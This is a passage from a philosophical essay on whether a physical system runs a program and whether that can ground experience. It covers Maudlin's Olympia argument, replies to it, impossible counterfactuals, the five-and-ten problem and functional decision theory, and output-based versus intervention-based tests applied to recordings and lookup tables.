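Finally, the intervention test checks the process as well as the result. The three adders in the table all show 6 for 1, 2 and 3, so the output test treats them alike if we describe only their displays and suppose a different total. We can apply the output test to a single step by treating "1 + 2" as a program of its own, but the adder that stores this sum without using it then passes, because its memory would have held something else if 1 + 2 had been different. The output test requires only that something physical depends on the step's result, while the intervention test also requires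 the rest of the computation to use that result.

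## The view that unrealised alternatives cannot matter

The output test and the intervention test both depend on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. This seems harmless when the program checks for prime numbers. It is harder to accept when computationalists use such a test to say where minds are, because a toothache seems to depend on what is going on in somebody's head, not on what would have gone on there otherwise. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this doubt into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He argues that three claims cannot all be true:

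1. Sufficiency: for any kind of experience, there is a program and an input such that every machine that runs the program on that input has the experience while it does so.
2. Necessity: a system has an experience only if it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: what a system experiences during a period depends entirely on the physical activity in it during that period.

Computationalists can hardly give up sufficiency or necessity. Most people who study the brain assume something like supervenience.

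### A machine that replays one run

Maudlin starts with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules while reading and writing symbols on a tape. He calls it Klara and supposes it runs a program that produces a toothache. Klara can be made of anything, but he imagines it as clockwork, with a row of water troughs, each full or empty, as its tape.

A single run on a known tape visits the troughs in a known order, so Maudlin arranges them in that order. Where the run returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. Klara's reading head now only has to move steadily to the right.

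A much simpler machine can do the same job with an arm that carries a hose along the row. The arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled and knocks out the drain plugs of those she would have emptied, while barriers keep the water out of the rest. It changes the tape exactly as Klara would have, but it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. The machine processes no information, so by the necessity condition it has no toothache.

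Maudlin then adds the missing sensitivity. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, jammed by a block of wood in the state that the run reaches at that step. A latch holds a float in each trough at the water level expected there, and opens when the arm arrives. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block. That copy of Klara then takes over and the arm stops.

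The complete machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, follows the program's rules on every possible tape. He holds that this is enough for a machine to be programmed in a certain way, so Olympia runs the program. On the original tape, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays motionless.

Finally, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy without letting it touch them. If a chain removed the wood, the gears would jam on the metal.

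| Machine | What happens on the original tape | What would happen on a different tape | Does it run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | The arm fills and empties troughs | The arm would make the same movements | No |
| Olympia | The arm fills and empties troughs, and the latches open | A copy of Klara would take over | Yes |
| Olympia with the metal in place | The arm fills and empties troughs, and the latches open | A copy of Klara would jam | No |

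A computationalist has to say that Olympia has a toothache and that the metal removes it. But the same things happen in both runs, so by the supervenience thesis both must involve the same experience. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting over many runs. Each run produces a toothache until the chains become too weak to pull out the blocks, and then the toothaches stop, although no chain has moved in any run.

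Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on water troughs being the wrong material for a mind. He says he cannot understand how pulses of water could produce a toothache, but he finds it just as hard to understand how nerve impulses do.

### Whether experience depends only on what happens

Maudlin's argument depends mainly on the supervenience thesis. He supports it by pointing out that experiences occur at particular times, and that stimulating an area of the brain can cause a pain or a visual experience at that moment. He needs only a weak version, in which an object that never interacts with a system cannot affect whether the system has an experience.

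A computationalist might reply that the two runs of Olympia differ physically because different things would have happened on another tape. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes neither its path nor how a physicist would explain that path. It affects only what the ball would have done after a different launch. He adds that if any difference in counterfactuals counts as a difference in physical activity, a dualist could also satisfy the thesis by counting every difference in the soul as one.

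In his most persuasive case, researchers record every neuron in a brain twice and find the same pattern of firing both times. Between the recordings, somebody cut a connection that the brain wasn't using in either period. The computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. Computationalists rely on similar intuitions when they ask us, as they often do, to imagine replacing neurons with silicon chips one at a time. They expect us to agree that the mind would survive because the chips pass on the same signals. If a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, it is hard to see why we should trust our intuitions about the chips.

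In their 2025 survey of objections to consciousness in digital systems, Campero and colleagues restate the problem that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active, not ones that would have stayed idle anyway. This fits the supervenience thesis but is weak evidence for it, because a drug that changes what happens in a brain also changes what would have happened there.

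It is hard to imagine a direct test of this view. A researcher could disable only the connections that a brain isn't using and ask the person whether anything felt different. But the answer is itself a result of brain activity, so if the activity stays the same, the answer will too.

Not everyone accepts the thesis. Campero and colleagues mention integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's whole causal structure and counts inactive parts as well as active ones. They also point out that a zero in an artificial neural network carries information, and so does a neuron that doesn't fire. These examples show that a part can contribute by staying inactive while the system is using it. The jammed copies of Klara are a harder case, because nothing in the run uses them.

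### A film and a robot

Bruno Marchal had published a related argument in French in 1988. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) describes his thought experiment, in which an artificial brain in a glass plate has neurons that signal to each other with light. A camera films the brain during a conscious episode. Somebody then cuts some of the links between neurons and projects the film back onto the plate, so that the light makes each neuron fire at the same point in the episode as before. The neurons go through the same states, although they no longer control one another.

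Marchal then removes the plate, arguing that it no longer has any effect, and switches off the projector's light for the same reason. Only a moving strip of film is left. Since motion is relative, a stationary film with a moving observer should work just as well, and the film would then be conscious only while somebody moved past it.

The film argument needs no spare machinery, but it is open to a reply that Maudlin makes to a similar story by Arnold Zuboff, in which devices trigger separated neurons on a fixed schedule. Maudlin says the story doesn't trouble a computationalist, because a neuron that would fire whatever the others did is no longer part of the same program. The same is true of the neurons under the projector, so a computationalist can say that the experience ended when somebody cut the links between them. Olympia avoids this reply because its spare machinery preserves all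 the counterfactuals.

Marchal's later steps also require more than Maudlin's thesis. Maudlin removes only objects that never interact with the rest of the system, whereas the projected light makes the neurons in the plate fire, so removing the plate changes the physical activity.

Marchal and Maudlin also draw opposite conclusions. Maudlin gives up computationalism and keeps the claim that minds depend on physical events, while Marchal does the reverse. In an online discussion, Bruno Marchal (2009) wrote that both arguments show that consciousness is "not related to any physical activity at all".

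Bishop aims his version at Chalmers, who requires a system to have the right counterfactuals before it counts as running a program. Bishop imagines a robot with a camera fixed on a red square. It repeatedly reports the square's colour, and we grant that its program gives it an experience of bright red. At each point where the program could branch, we delete the path that the robot doesn't take, until the program is a single sequence of steps. If the deleted paths mattered, the robot's experience would have to change at some point because we removed instructions that it never carried out.

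Bishop's argument starts from an ordinary program, so objections to Olympia's strange construction don't apply to it. It also adapts one of Chalmers's own arguments, in which chips gradually replace neurons and experience does not fade. Chalmers objected that the chips preserve a brain's sensitivity to its input, while Bishop's deletions turn a responsive robot into something that "merely acts like a clockwork toy".

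Bishop answers that a robot can lose sensitivity to its input without losing its experience. Suppose damage disconnects the camera from the memory that stores its picture, and the memory holds a red square from then on. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but we have no reason to think it has stopped experiencing red.

Chalmers could still distinguish the damaged robot from the clockwork one. The damaged robot no longer responds to the outside world, but the rest of its program still responds to the stored picture. If somebody changed the picture to a green square, the robot would report green, but it would not do so after all of Bishop's deletions. The damaged memory therefore shows that experience can survive without sensitivity to the outside world, but not that it can survive when the parts of the program stop responding to each other.

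The gradual deletion argument is also weaker than it seems. A defender of counterfactuals doesn't have to say which deletion ends the experience, because the experience could fade gradually as the robot's responses become more limited. But they still have to explain how an instruction that never runs could contribute to the experience, which is Maudlin's question again.

### Replies that deny Olympia is running the program

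The supervenience thesis can still be true if Olympia doesn't really run the program on the original tape. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's own mechanism, not the contents of the troughs, moves its arm.

This reply depends on what counts as an active cause. When the arm releases a float on a full trough, the water holds the float up. Without the water, the float would drop, start a copy of Klara and stop the arm. So the water keeps the arm moving by preventing something that would have stopped it. Some philosophers count such prevention as causation, and on their view the input helps cause Olympia's movements. Barnes's condition excludes Olympia only if a cause has to act more directly than this. But the condition mustn't be so strict that it also excludes ordinary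 computers, in which a stored 0 may be just the absence of a charge.

The reply also changes what computationalism claims. Having the right dispositions is no longer enough, because a machine's activity must also have the right causal history. Maudlin would accept much of this, since he concludes that a theory of mind has to consider which parts of a system actually cause its behaviour, as well as what the system would do in other circumstances.

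In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) denies that the spare machinery is necessary. On his account, computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others. Jamming the copies of Klara does not affect the computation on the original tape, so there is no conflict with supervenience.

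It is then hard to explain why the arm alone isn't running the program on the one tape it handles correctly. If the arm is running it, a machine that ignores its input can have a toothache, which contradicts the necessity condition. A natural answer is that the active parts must be disposed to respond to the tape, as Klara's gears are and the arm is not. This answer still relies on counterfactuals, but only about the active parts.

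In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein accepts that Olympia computes. He classes it with Turing's O-machines, which can get some answers from an outside source, called an oracle, without working them out. He argues that a machine that merely reproduces a planned series of changes belongs in this class, even if it would behave like a Turing machine in other circumstances. Olympia would then not undermine claims about Turing machines and their equivalents. But on this view, two machines with the same table of rules can differ in the way that matters for consciousness, so a computationalist has to specify which basic operations a conscious machine must use.

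### Replies that give up the thesis or make the alternatives real

A computationalist can also accept that the piece of metal matters. In an exchange with Marchal, Christopher Maloney (1999) argued in *Re: Implementation* that a computation depends on the whole physical structure, including parts that are idle during a particular run, because those parts affect the counterfactuals and therefore determine which program is running. Marchal asked how an inactive block could be necessary for an experience.

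Maloney's answer is consistent and requires no change to the definition of running a program. But it implies that cutting an unused connection could end a person's experience without changing anything the person does or says. Integrated information theory gives this answer only limited support. It holds that inactive parts can matter to consciousness, but it also implies that systems that perform the same function can differ in consciousness, which many computationalists would reject.

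Standish offers another way out. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the alternatives happen in other branches of the world. Some branches contain the same machine with a different tape, and even a machine with no input will sometimes go wrong because of noise. In those branches the copies of Klara do move, so they aren't inert in the world as a whole. Brent Meeker had similarly suggested, in *Re: Maudlin's argument*, that the argument works only in a classical world.

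This reply depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics that many physicists reject. It is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for the supervenience thesis. Maudlin argued that an object cannot affect an experience without interacting with the system that has it. A copy of Klara in another branch affects the arm in this branch no more than a jammed copy beside it does. A computationalist who uses the reply has to accept that experience in this branch depends on activity in other branches.

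Standish also thinks that a world with so many branches would contain every possible human experience. He argues that if computationalism is also true, the underlying physical world would not help explain what anyone observes, and the laws of physics would have to follow from the mathematics of computation. He accepts this conclusion, but most people who want to defend a physical account of the mind would not.

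### Running a program and having an experience

Discussions of these arguments often confuse the claim that unrealised alternatives are irrelevant to whether a system runs a program with the claim that they are irrelevant to whether it has an experience. Maudlin's argument cannot support the claim about programs, because it assumes the opposite. If only actual events determined which program a machine was running, the metal would not affect which program it ran, and there would be no conflict with the supervenience thesis. Klein (2018), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, also points out that Maudlin takes for granted that suitable counterfactual conditions can block triviality arguments.

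Maudlin concludes that running a program cannot be enough for a mind, but allows that it may be necessary. He adds that the system's activity must directly support the counterfactuals, as a brain's does. On this view, Olympia could lack a toothache both with and without the metal, and a silicon brain could still be conscious. Campero and colleagues therefore classify the objection as one against computationalism that leaves consciousness in digital machines possible.

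Bishop goes further and argues that once the robot's program has become a single line of steps, any ordinary object can go through the same steps under Putnam's mapping. He concludes that if the robot sees red, so does a stone, and he takes this to refute the computational view. But the supervenience thesis applies only while the physical activity stays the same, which may be true when unused paths are deleted but is not true when a stone replaces the robot's computer. Bishop therefore has to assume that the stone runs the same steps because somebody can label its states that way. Showing that unused instructions don't affect experience does not establish this assumption about what it is to run a program.

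Chalmers's conditions and the output test could each be correct about which systems run which programs even if experience depends on something else. Olympia's metal does not affect the output test in the way it affects Chalmers's conditions, because a different tape would make a different program.

Maudlin considers whether computationalists could limit their claim to intelligence and understanding, which seem to depend more on dispositions than a toothache does. He thinks the same problem would arise. Solving a particular problem is an event, and if the solution counts as intelligent only when the right program is running, Olympia solves the problem intelligently without the metal and stupidly with it. That sounds absurd if "intelligently" describes how the machine reached this one answer, but less so if it describes what the machine can do, since Olympia with the metal in place would fail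 on other problems.

An agent deciding what to do has to compare what would follow from each of its options, and all but one of them will remain unrealised. Kosoy and Appel use the output test to find where an agent's choice makes a difference, so they need the alternatives even if these have no bearing on whether someone has a toothache. Maudlin's objection applies to their theory only if being present in the world, in their sense, is also supposed to guarantee that the agent experiences something.

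## Whether "had the output been different" makes sense

We begin the output test by supposing that a program returns something it cannot return. This is easy to miss with P, because someone who hasn't done the divisions can imagine either answer being right. It is much harder to miss with a program whose whole text is "print 0". Anyone who can read the program knows what it prints, and "print 1" would be a different program, so it is unclear what we are supposing when we suppose that "print 0" had printed 1.

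Some philosophers think anything follows from the supposition that the output had been different. Others think it describes an impossible world, in which only some things follow. Kosoy takes it to be about what an observer has not yet ruled out. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, would replace it with the supposition that a different program had been in the original's place.

### If every such conditional is true

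Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals around 1970. To assess "if A had happened, B would have happened", we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens and check whether B happens there too. P doesn't return 1 in any possible world, so no world can make "if P had returned 1, B would have happened" false, and it counts as true whatever B is. "Every unicorn is a fish" is true for the same reason, since there are no unicorns to make it false. Philosophers call this view vacuism.

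Taken literally, the output test would not work if vacuism were true, because every object would both pass and fail it for every program. "If P had returned 1, the box would have looked different" would be true of both the wired box and the gravel, and so would "if P had returned 1, the box would have looked the same".

Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends vacuism with a principle that is hard to deny: if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B, whatever B is.

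He also points to mathematical proofs that start from a false supposition. To show that there is no largest prime, we suppose that p were the largest, multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to p, and add 1. The result would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, and there would be no larger primes to divide it by. It would also not be prime, because it is larger than p. This contradiction shows that p is not the largest prime. The proof uses two conditionals with the same impossible supposition and opposite conclusions, and both must be true for the proof to work.

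The evidence against vacuism consists mostly of conditionals that sound false. Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is the impossible task of constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In an example based on one by Daniel Nolan, the conditional is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. That seems plainly wrong, since the children could not have known and had more urgent worries.

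Williamson replies that we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb. We imagine that the supposition holds, decide whether the conclusion would then be true, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. He argues that this rule usually works but fails for impossible suppositions. In the proof about primes, we reject "this number is both prime and not prime" even while supposing that p is the largest prime, yet we accept the conditional with that conclusion.

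If Williamson is right, an observer applies the rule where it is unreliable when she supposes that P returns 1 and concludes that the lamp would be lit. Her calculation might still be useful, but she couldn't learn from it what would have happened if P had returned 1.

### Worlds with different arithmetic

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the common-sense view that some conditionals with impossible suppositions are true and others false. The usual way to allow for this view, which Nolan helped to develop, is to add impossible worlds to the standard account. "If P had returned 1, the gravel would have moved" can then be false, because the gravel stays still in the closest world where P returns 1.

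Whether the lamp would have been lit depends on which world is closest to ours. In one candidate, the circuit in the wired box still follows P, so the lamp is lit. In another, every atom in the box is exactly where it is in our world, so the lamp is dark, and only the arithmetic is different. The second world is physically more like ours. If it counts as the closest, nothing physical ever depends on a program's output, and no program is present anywhere. To avoid this, the ranking has to favour worlds in which the circuit keeps following P, but not worlds in which the gravel does. Drawing up such a ranking requires already having decided which of the two boxes runs P.

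Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have proposed a general way to rank impossible worlds, which starts by counting how many sentences in each world conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that counting gives a useful measure, especially when both worlds being compared contain infinitely many sentences.

In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) argues that some conditionals of this kind are false, without relying on what sounds right. He argues that mathematicians need such false conditionals in relative computability theory, which compares problems that no algorithm can solve. These include the halting problem, the validity problem (determining which sentences of a standard system of logic are logically valid), and the problem of determining which sentences of arithmetic are true. According to the theory, if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm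 could also solve the halting problem. But it is false that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also determine which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Algorithms are abstract objects, so on the usual view they either exist necessarily or cannot exist at all. Both conditionals therefore have impossible antecedents, and vacuism makes both of them true. For any two unsolvable problems, it would then be true that if there were an algorithm for one, there would be an algorithm for the other. The theory studies when this relation holds and when it fails, so Jenny concludes that vacuism would leave it with nothing to study.

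A vacuist can answer that the conditionals are shorthand for claims that don't require an impossible algorithm. Mathematicians prove these results using imaginary computers with an oracle, here a store of correct answers to one unsolvable problem. A computer that can look up which sentences are valid can work out which programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Jenny accepts that the comparison gives the right results. He objects that mathematicians first understood the relation through the conditionals and then used that understanding to choose a definition. Hartley Rogers, whose textbook was the main one in the field for about twenty years, rejects a narrower definition because it leaves out a case in which one problem is intuitively reducible to another. This is good evidence about how people learn the theory, but weaker evidence that the theory needs the conditionals,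 since the theorems about oracles would hold without them.

Other paraphrases work less well. One refers to machines that finish infinitely many steps in two minutes by taking one minute for the first step and then half as long for each step as for the one before. Such a machine could solve the validity problem, but it would also make some problems count as reducible to each other when they are not. The conditionals also can't mean that the conclusion follows necessarily from the supposition, because then adding to the supposition could never make a true conditional false. It is true that if the validity problem were solvable, the halting problem would be solvable and arithmetical truth would not, but this becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is solvable.

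Jenny then builds a model in which some of the conditionals are false. Each "world" in the model is a collection of problems that count as solvable, and the worlds are ordered by difficulty, with the actual world at the bottom. In the closest world where the validity problem is solvable, the halting problem is solvable too, but arithmetical truth is not. No outright contradiction holds in any of these worlds, so conditionals that begin with one are still trivially true.

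The model avoids the difficulty of deciding which worlds are closest because the mathematics of unsolvable problems provides an ordering. No comparable ordering exists for worlds in which 91 is prime, or in which "print 0" prints 1. If Jenny's argument succeeds, vacuism is false in general, but we still have no way to work out whether the lamp would have been lit.

### The five-and-ten problem

The material conditional in logic, "if A, then B", is false only when A is true and B is false, so evaluating it doesn't require considering other possible worlds. An agent that makes decisions by proving such conditionals about its own actions can go wrong, as a simple choice shows.

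An agent that knows its own source code can take and keep either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. Before choosing, it spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The program seems sensible, since the 10 is worth more.

Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

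1. Suppose there is a proof of S that I will find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, I will take the 5.
3. I will then get 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because I won't take the 10, and a material conditional with a false supposition is true.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove S, and given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

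The agent has proved nothing false. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and it doesn't take the 10 because it has proved this conditional. Taylor (2020) discusses such cases as "spurious counterfactuals" in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. A common remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves which action it will take immediately does the opposite. A consistent agent can then never prove that it will take the 5. But a commenter on Taylor's essay points out that the rule fails in another puzzle, Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross it.

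An output test based on proofs would fail for the same reason. Once an observer has proved that P returns 0, she can prove opposite conditionals about the lamp, both for the wired box and for the gravel. If P is "print 0", she can do this as soon as she has read the program.

### What functional decision theory leaves undefined

The problem has attracted attention mainly because a well-known theory of rational choice depends on solving it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. They argue that an agent should ask which output of that function would lead to the best result, not just what its physical action would cause.

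The difference matters in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent's action cannot change the contents, which seems like a reason to take both. But suppose the predictor made its prediction by running the agent's own decision function. If the function had returned "take both", the predictor would have got the same answer and left the closed box empty. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box.

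The link between the agent and the predictor is logical, not causal. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on the theory, calls it subjunctive dependence. If we suppose that a function's output is different from what it actually is, all its implementations still have the same output as each other. But a deterministic agent has only one possible output, so supposing any other means supposing something impossible. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that both papers admit there is still no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

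If the function's output had been different, the output of an exact copy would have to be different too. It is less clear what should happen to a predictor that uses a simplified model of the agent, or to a different procedure that always gives the same answers. Soares and Fallenstein try graphical models and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. A graph can show what depends on the function, but somebody has to decide where to draw the arrows. Proof search has to avoid the five-and-ten problem.

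Functional decision theory cannot supply the counterfactuals for the output test either. To apply that theory, an agent has to know which physical systems run its decision function, and the output test is supposed to establish that kind of fact.

Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements might help. Logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does this for statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders bet on them. The prices serve as probabilities, and the method sets them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a program's outputs look random to every such trader and about a tenth of them are 1, the method learns to give each output about a 10 percent probability of being 1 until it has time to compute that output.

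Logical induction is a good account of how to be uncertain about P before doing the divisions, but it doesn't cover what would follow if P returned something other than its actual output. As the proof that P returns 0 takes effect, the probability that P returns 1 shrinks towards 0, and probabilities conditional on P returning 1 become unreliable. Logical induction also gives a single probability for each statement, whereas Kosoy and Appel's definition needs a set of distributions for any program to count as absent.

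### Another program instead of another output

Taylor proposes to give up impossible suppositions. In her example, a robot reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it asks what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Code A returns X on the observations the robot had made, so it is contradictory to suppose that the robot ran A and took Y. Taylor says the robot should instead suppose that it had different source code, B, which returns Y. It would then also have read B instead of A, so there is no contradiction.

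Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code, because the code the robot finds depends on how it would act in every situation. Supposing that the robot's code had been B also means supposing that its programmers wrote B and that something led them to do so. She expects this chain of causes to end in different random events, different initial conditions or different laws of physics.

"Print 0" is an easy case on this view. If the machine had correctly printed 1, it would have contained another program, such as "print 1". The choice of program is less clear for more complicated code, because many programs return Y in the given situation. A commenter suggested a program exactly like A except in that one situation. Taylor agreed that the choice is not fully determined, though she thinks it makes no difference in most decisions.

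Abram Demski raised a more serious worry in the same discussion. Suppose an agent has often had to choose between going left, which always pays 10, and going right, which pays 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. A world that produced such code might be very different from ours, and going right might pay 100 there. The agent would then go right because of a reward that exists only in the imagined world. Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger, since it requires imagining that a program built to pick the best option returns the worse one. She claimed only to have a theory that doesn't run into contradictions from the start, not a finished one.

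This may work as an account of choice. It is less useful for finding programs, because we can't ask "what if this box had contained another program?" without already knowing which program it contains. For the wired box, we could imagine replacing the circuit with one that returns 1 for 91, and the lamp would light. For the gravel, we would first have to say what it would mean for it to contain a different program, and under Putnam's mapping almost any rearrangement would count.

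### What the observer has not ruled out

Kosoy treats "P returns 1" as a possibility that an observer has not excluded, and the observer supposes it by setting aside any beliefs that conflict with it. Two familiar sentences show how this differs from an ordinary counterfactual. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," which is about what to conclude on learning that Oswald didn't do it. Most people reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have," which is about how history would have gone. Kosoy's procedure is closer to the first, although she describes the test in terms of counterfactuals.

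A vacuist can accept this reading. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* argues that when conditionals with impossible suppositions are not trivially true, we are reading them as claims about knowledge. Williamson says his defence of vacuism mainly concerns other readings. So he and Kosoy could both be right, as long as the output test makes no claim about what would have happened in an impossible world.

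Kosoy's reading has the advantage of giving definite results, such as the probability of at least 0.6 for the lamp with the stray current, without requiring anyone to rank impossible worlds. But the result depends on what the observer knows, since a program whose output she has already settled counts as present even in gravel. Kosoy says that the universe is, roughly speaking, always running 2 + 2. This is acceptable for 2 + 2 or "print 0", which take almost no work, but harder to accept for P, where the answer changes when the observer does a little arithmetic.

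Taylor had earlier held a similar view about decisions, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the agent's own uncertainty before it acts. She moved away from this view partly because it makes another agent's choice hard to judge. An observer with more time to compute may already know what the agent's code returns, and the conditionals that guided the agent's choice are then trivially true for the observer. Two observers of the same box can differ in the same way, which raises the separate question of whether presence is an objective fact.

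The observer's beliefs must also connect programs with one another. Let R be a program that multiplies every pair of whole numbers from 2 to 45 and returns 0 if any product is 91, and 1 otherwise. R always agrees with P but never divides. Suppose a box runs R and shows the output on its lamp. Whether P is present depends on what the observer believes about the two programs.

| Observer's belief about P and R | Lamp if P returns 1 | Lamp if P returns 0 | Is P present? |
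|---|---|---|---|
| Their outputs are unrelated | lit or dark | lit or dark | not necessarily |
| They return the same output, which is unknown | lit | dark | yes |
| They both return 0 | no possibility left | dark | yes, and in gravel too |

An observer who sees no connection between the programs allows combinations of outputs that are mathematically impossible. One who knows that they agree finds P in a box that does none of P's divisions. If she also works out that P returns 0, she finds P everywhere. To get a useful answer, she needs to know enough mathematics to connect the programs that belong together, but not enough to work out what they return. It is hard to say where she should stop, because "P and R agree" is as much a mathematical truth as "P returns 0".

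Kosoy replies that the agent can learn such connections from evidence, just as it learns how programs are linked to physics, if it starts by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that one could build such a weighting by adapting the standard mathematical measure of simplicity to hypotheses with Knightian uncertainty. The agent can also use a computer to run programs and learn how their outputs are related. The rule that P and R agree for every number, once their ranges are adjusted, is short and general, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses should be able to discover it. This explains how an agent could form sensible beliefs, but nobody has proved that it would.

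The reply to the objection that the test depends on the observer's knowledge is strongest when the program is the agent's own code. An agent in the five-and-ten problem can keep both actions open until it decides. It can suppose that it takes the 5 and conclude that it gets 5, or suppose that it takes the 10 and conclude that it gets 10. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends in problems like Newcomb's, and they do so by making such suppositions.

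Such an agent also avoids the problem that Löb's theorem creates for the proof-based one. If it became certain that it would take the 5, there would be no possibilities left in which it took the 10. Kosoy and Appel's theory assigns the lowest possible loss to an option with no possibilities left, so the agent would take the 10, contrary to what it was certain of. Being certain that it will take the 5 therefore can't lead the agent to take it, although the comparison between the two notes is only meaningful while the agent is uncertain which it will take.

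By contrast, an investigator who wants to know whether a box runs P doesn't settle what P returns by her own decision, so once she has done the divisions, she can only set the answer aside for the test.

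## Cases on which the tests disagree

Once an investigator has set P's answer aside, she can apply the output test and the intervention test to the same object. The wired box passes both and the gravel fails both. The tests disagree about objects that hold a program's answer without going through the program's steps. Unless a source is named, the verdicts below come from applying the two definitions, not from published work. They also assume some limit on the translations the intervention test allows.

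### A recording of an earlier run

On Monday a processor runs P, and a log records each remainder and the final 0. On Wednesday a second machine plays the log back, showing the remainders one after another on a screen and leaving its lamp dark at the end.

If P had returned 1, the processor would have returned 1 on Monday, the log would end in a 1, and Wednesday's lamp would light. The distance is therefore 1, and P is certainly present. The intervention test gives the opposite result for Wednesday's machine. If somebody changes the 0 at the sixth stage to a 1, the machine moves on to the next line of the log, and the lamp stays dark. Entering 97 makes no difference either.

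The output test gives the correct result that the world ran P, since the processor ran it on Monday, but it doesn't distinguish Monday from the days after. Descriptions of the processor alone, the log in a drawer on Tuesday, and the lamp on Wednesday each give a distance of 1. Applying the test to single steps doesn't help, because "the remainder when 91 is divided by 4" affected the log as well as the processor.

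This matters little for Kosoy and Appel, because their agent only needs to know whether its code runs somewhere. It matters more to anyone who wants to use a program's presence to decide whether there is an experience, because experiences, such as toothaches, happen at particular times.

### Two identical lookup tables

A lookup table stores a ready-made answer for every input. Ned Block used one in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) to argue that intelligence is more than outward behaviour. His imaginary machine holds every sensible conversation of a limited length, which programmers have written out in advance. It finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. The machine would talk like a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

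The procedure in P works for every two-digit number, so there are 90 such programs. Suppose an engineer runs all of them and stores the answers in a table. Somebody else tosses a coin 90 times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and happens to get the same table. The chance of this is about 1 in 10²⁷.

If P had returned 1, the engineer's entry for 91 would have been 1, so P is present, and so are the other 89 programs. The coins would have landed the same way whatever P returned, so the second table gives no reason to think any of the programs is present. The two tables could be physically identical and still get different results, because the test uses a hypothesis about how each table was made.

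The intervention test gives the same result for both lookup tables. They pass if only the outputs have to match and fail if the division steps have to match too, because each table returns the right answer for every input but has no internal state that holds a remainder.

Yudkowsky's essay "GAZP vs. GLUT" (2008) gives a reason to care about the origin of a giant lookup table (GLUT). If a table talks like a conscious person, he argues, we should ask what filled it in, and look for the consciousness there. The output test also fits his view when a table is selected from random ones. Suppose the second workshop had thrown away random tables until one matched the correct answers. If P had returned 1, this table would have been thrown away too, so P is present by that test. That seems right, because whoever checked the tables had to know the answers.

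The lucky table would still mislead an agent that didn't know its history. "The entries match the programs' outputs" is a short hypothesis that fits all 90 entries, whereas if coin flips had produced them, the probability of this match would be 1 in 10²⁷. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses and can check the answers on its own computer would adopt the short hypothesis and wrongly conclude that the table depends on the programs.

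### Two algorithms for one function

Program A adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Program F multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050. A box runs F and displays the answer.

The intervention test shows that the box doesn't run A. Halfway through, A has a running total of 1,275, and raising it by 1 would have to raise the answer to 5,051, but the box has no running total to change.

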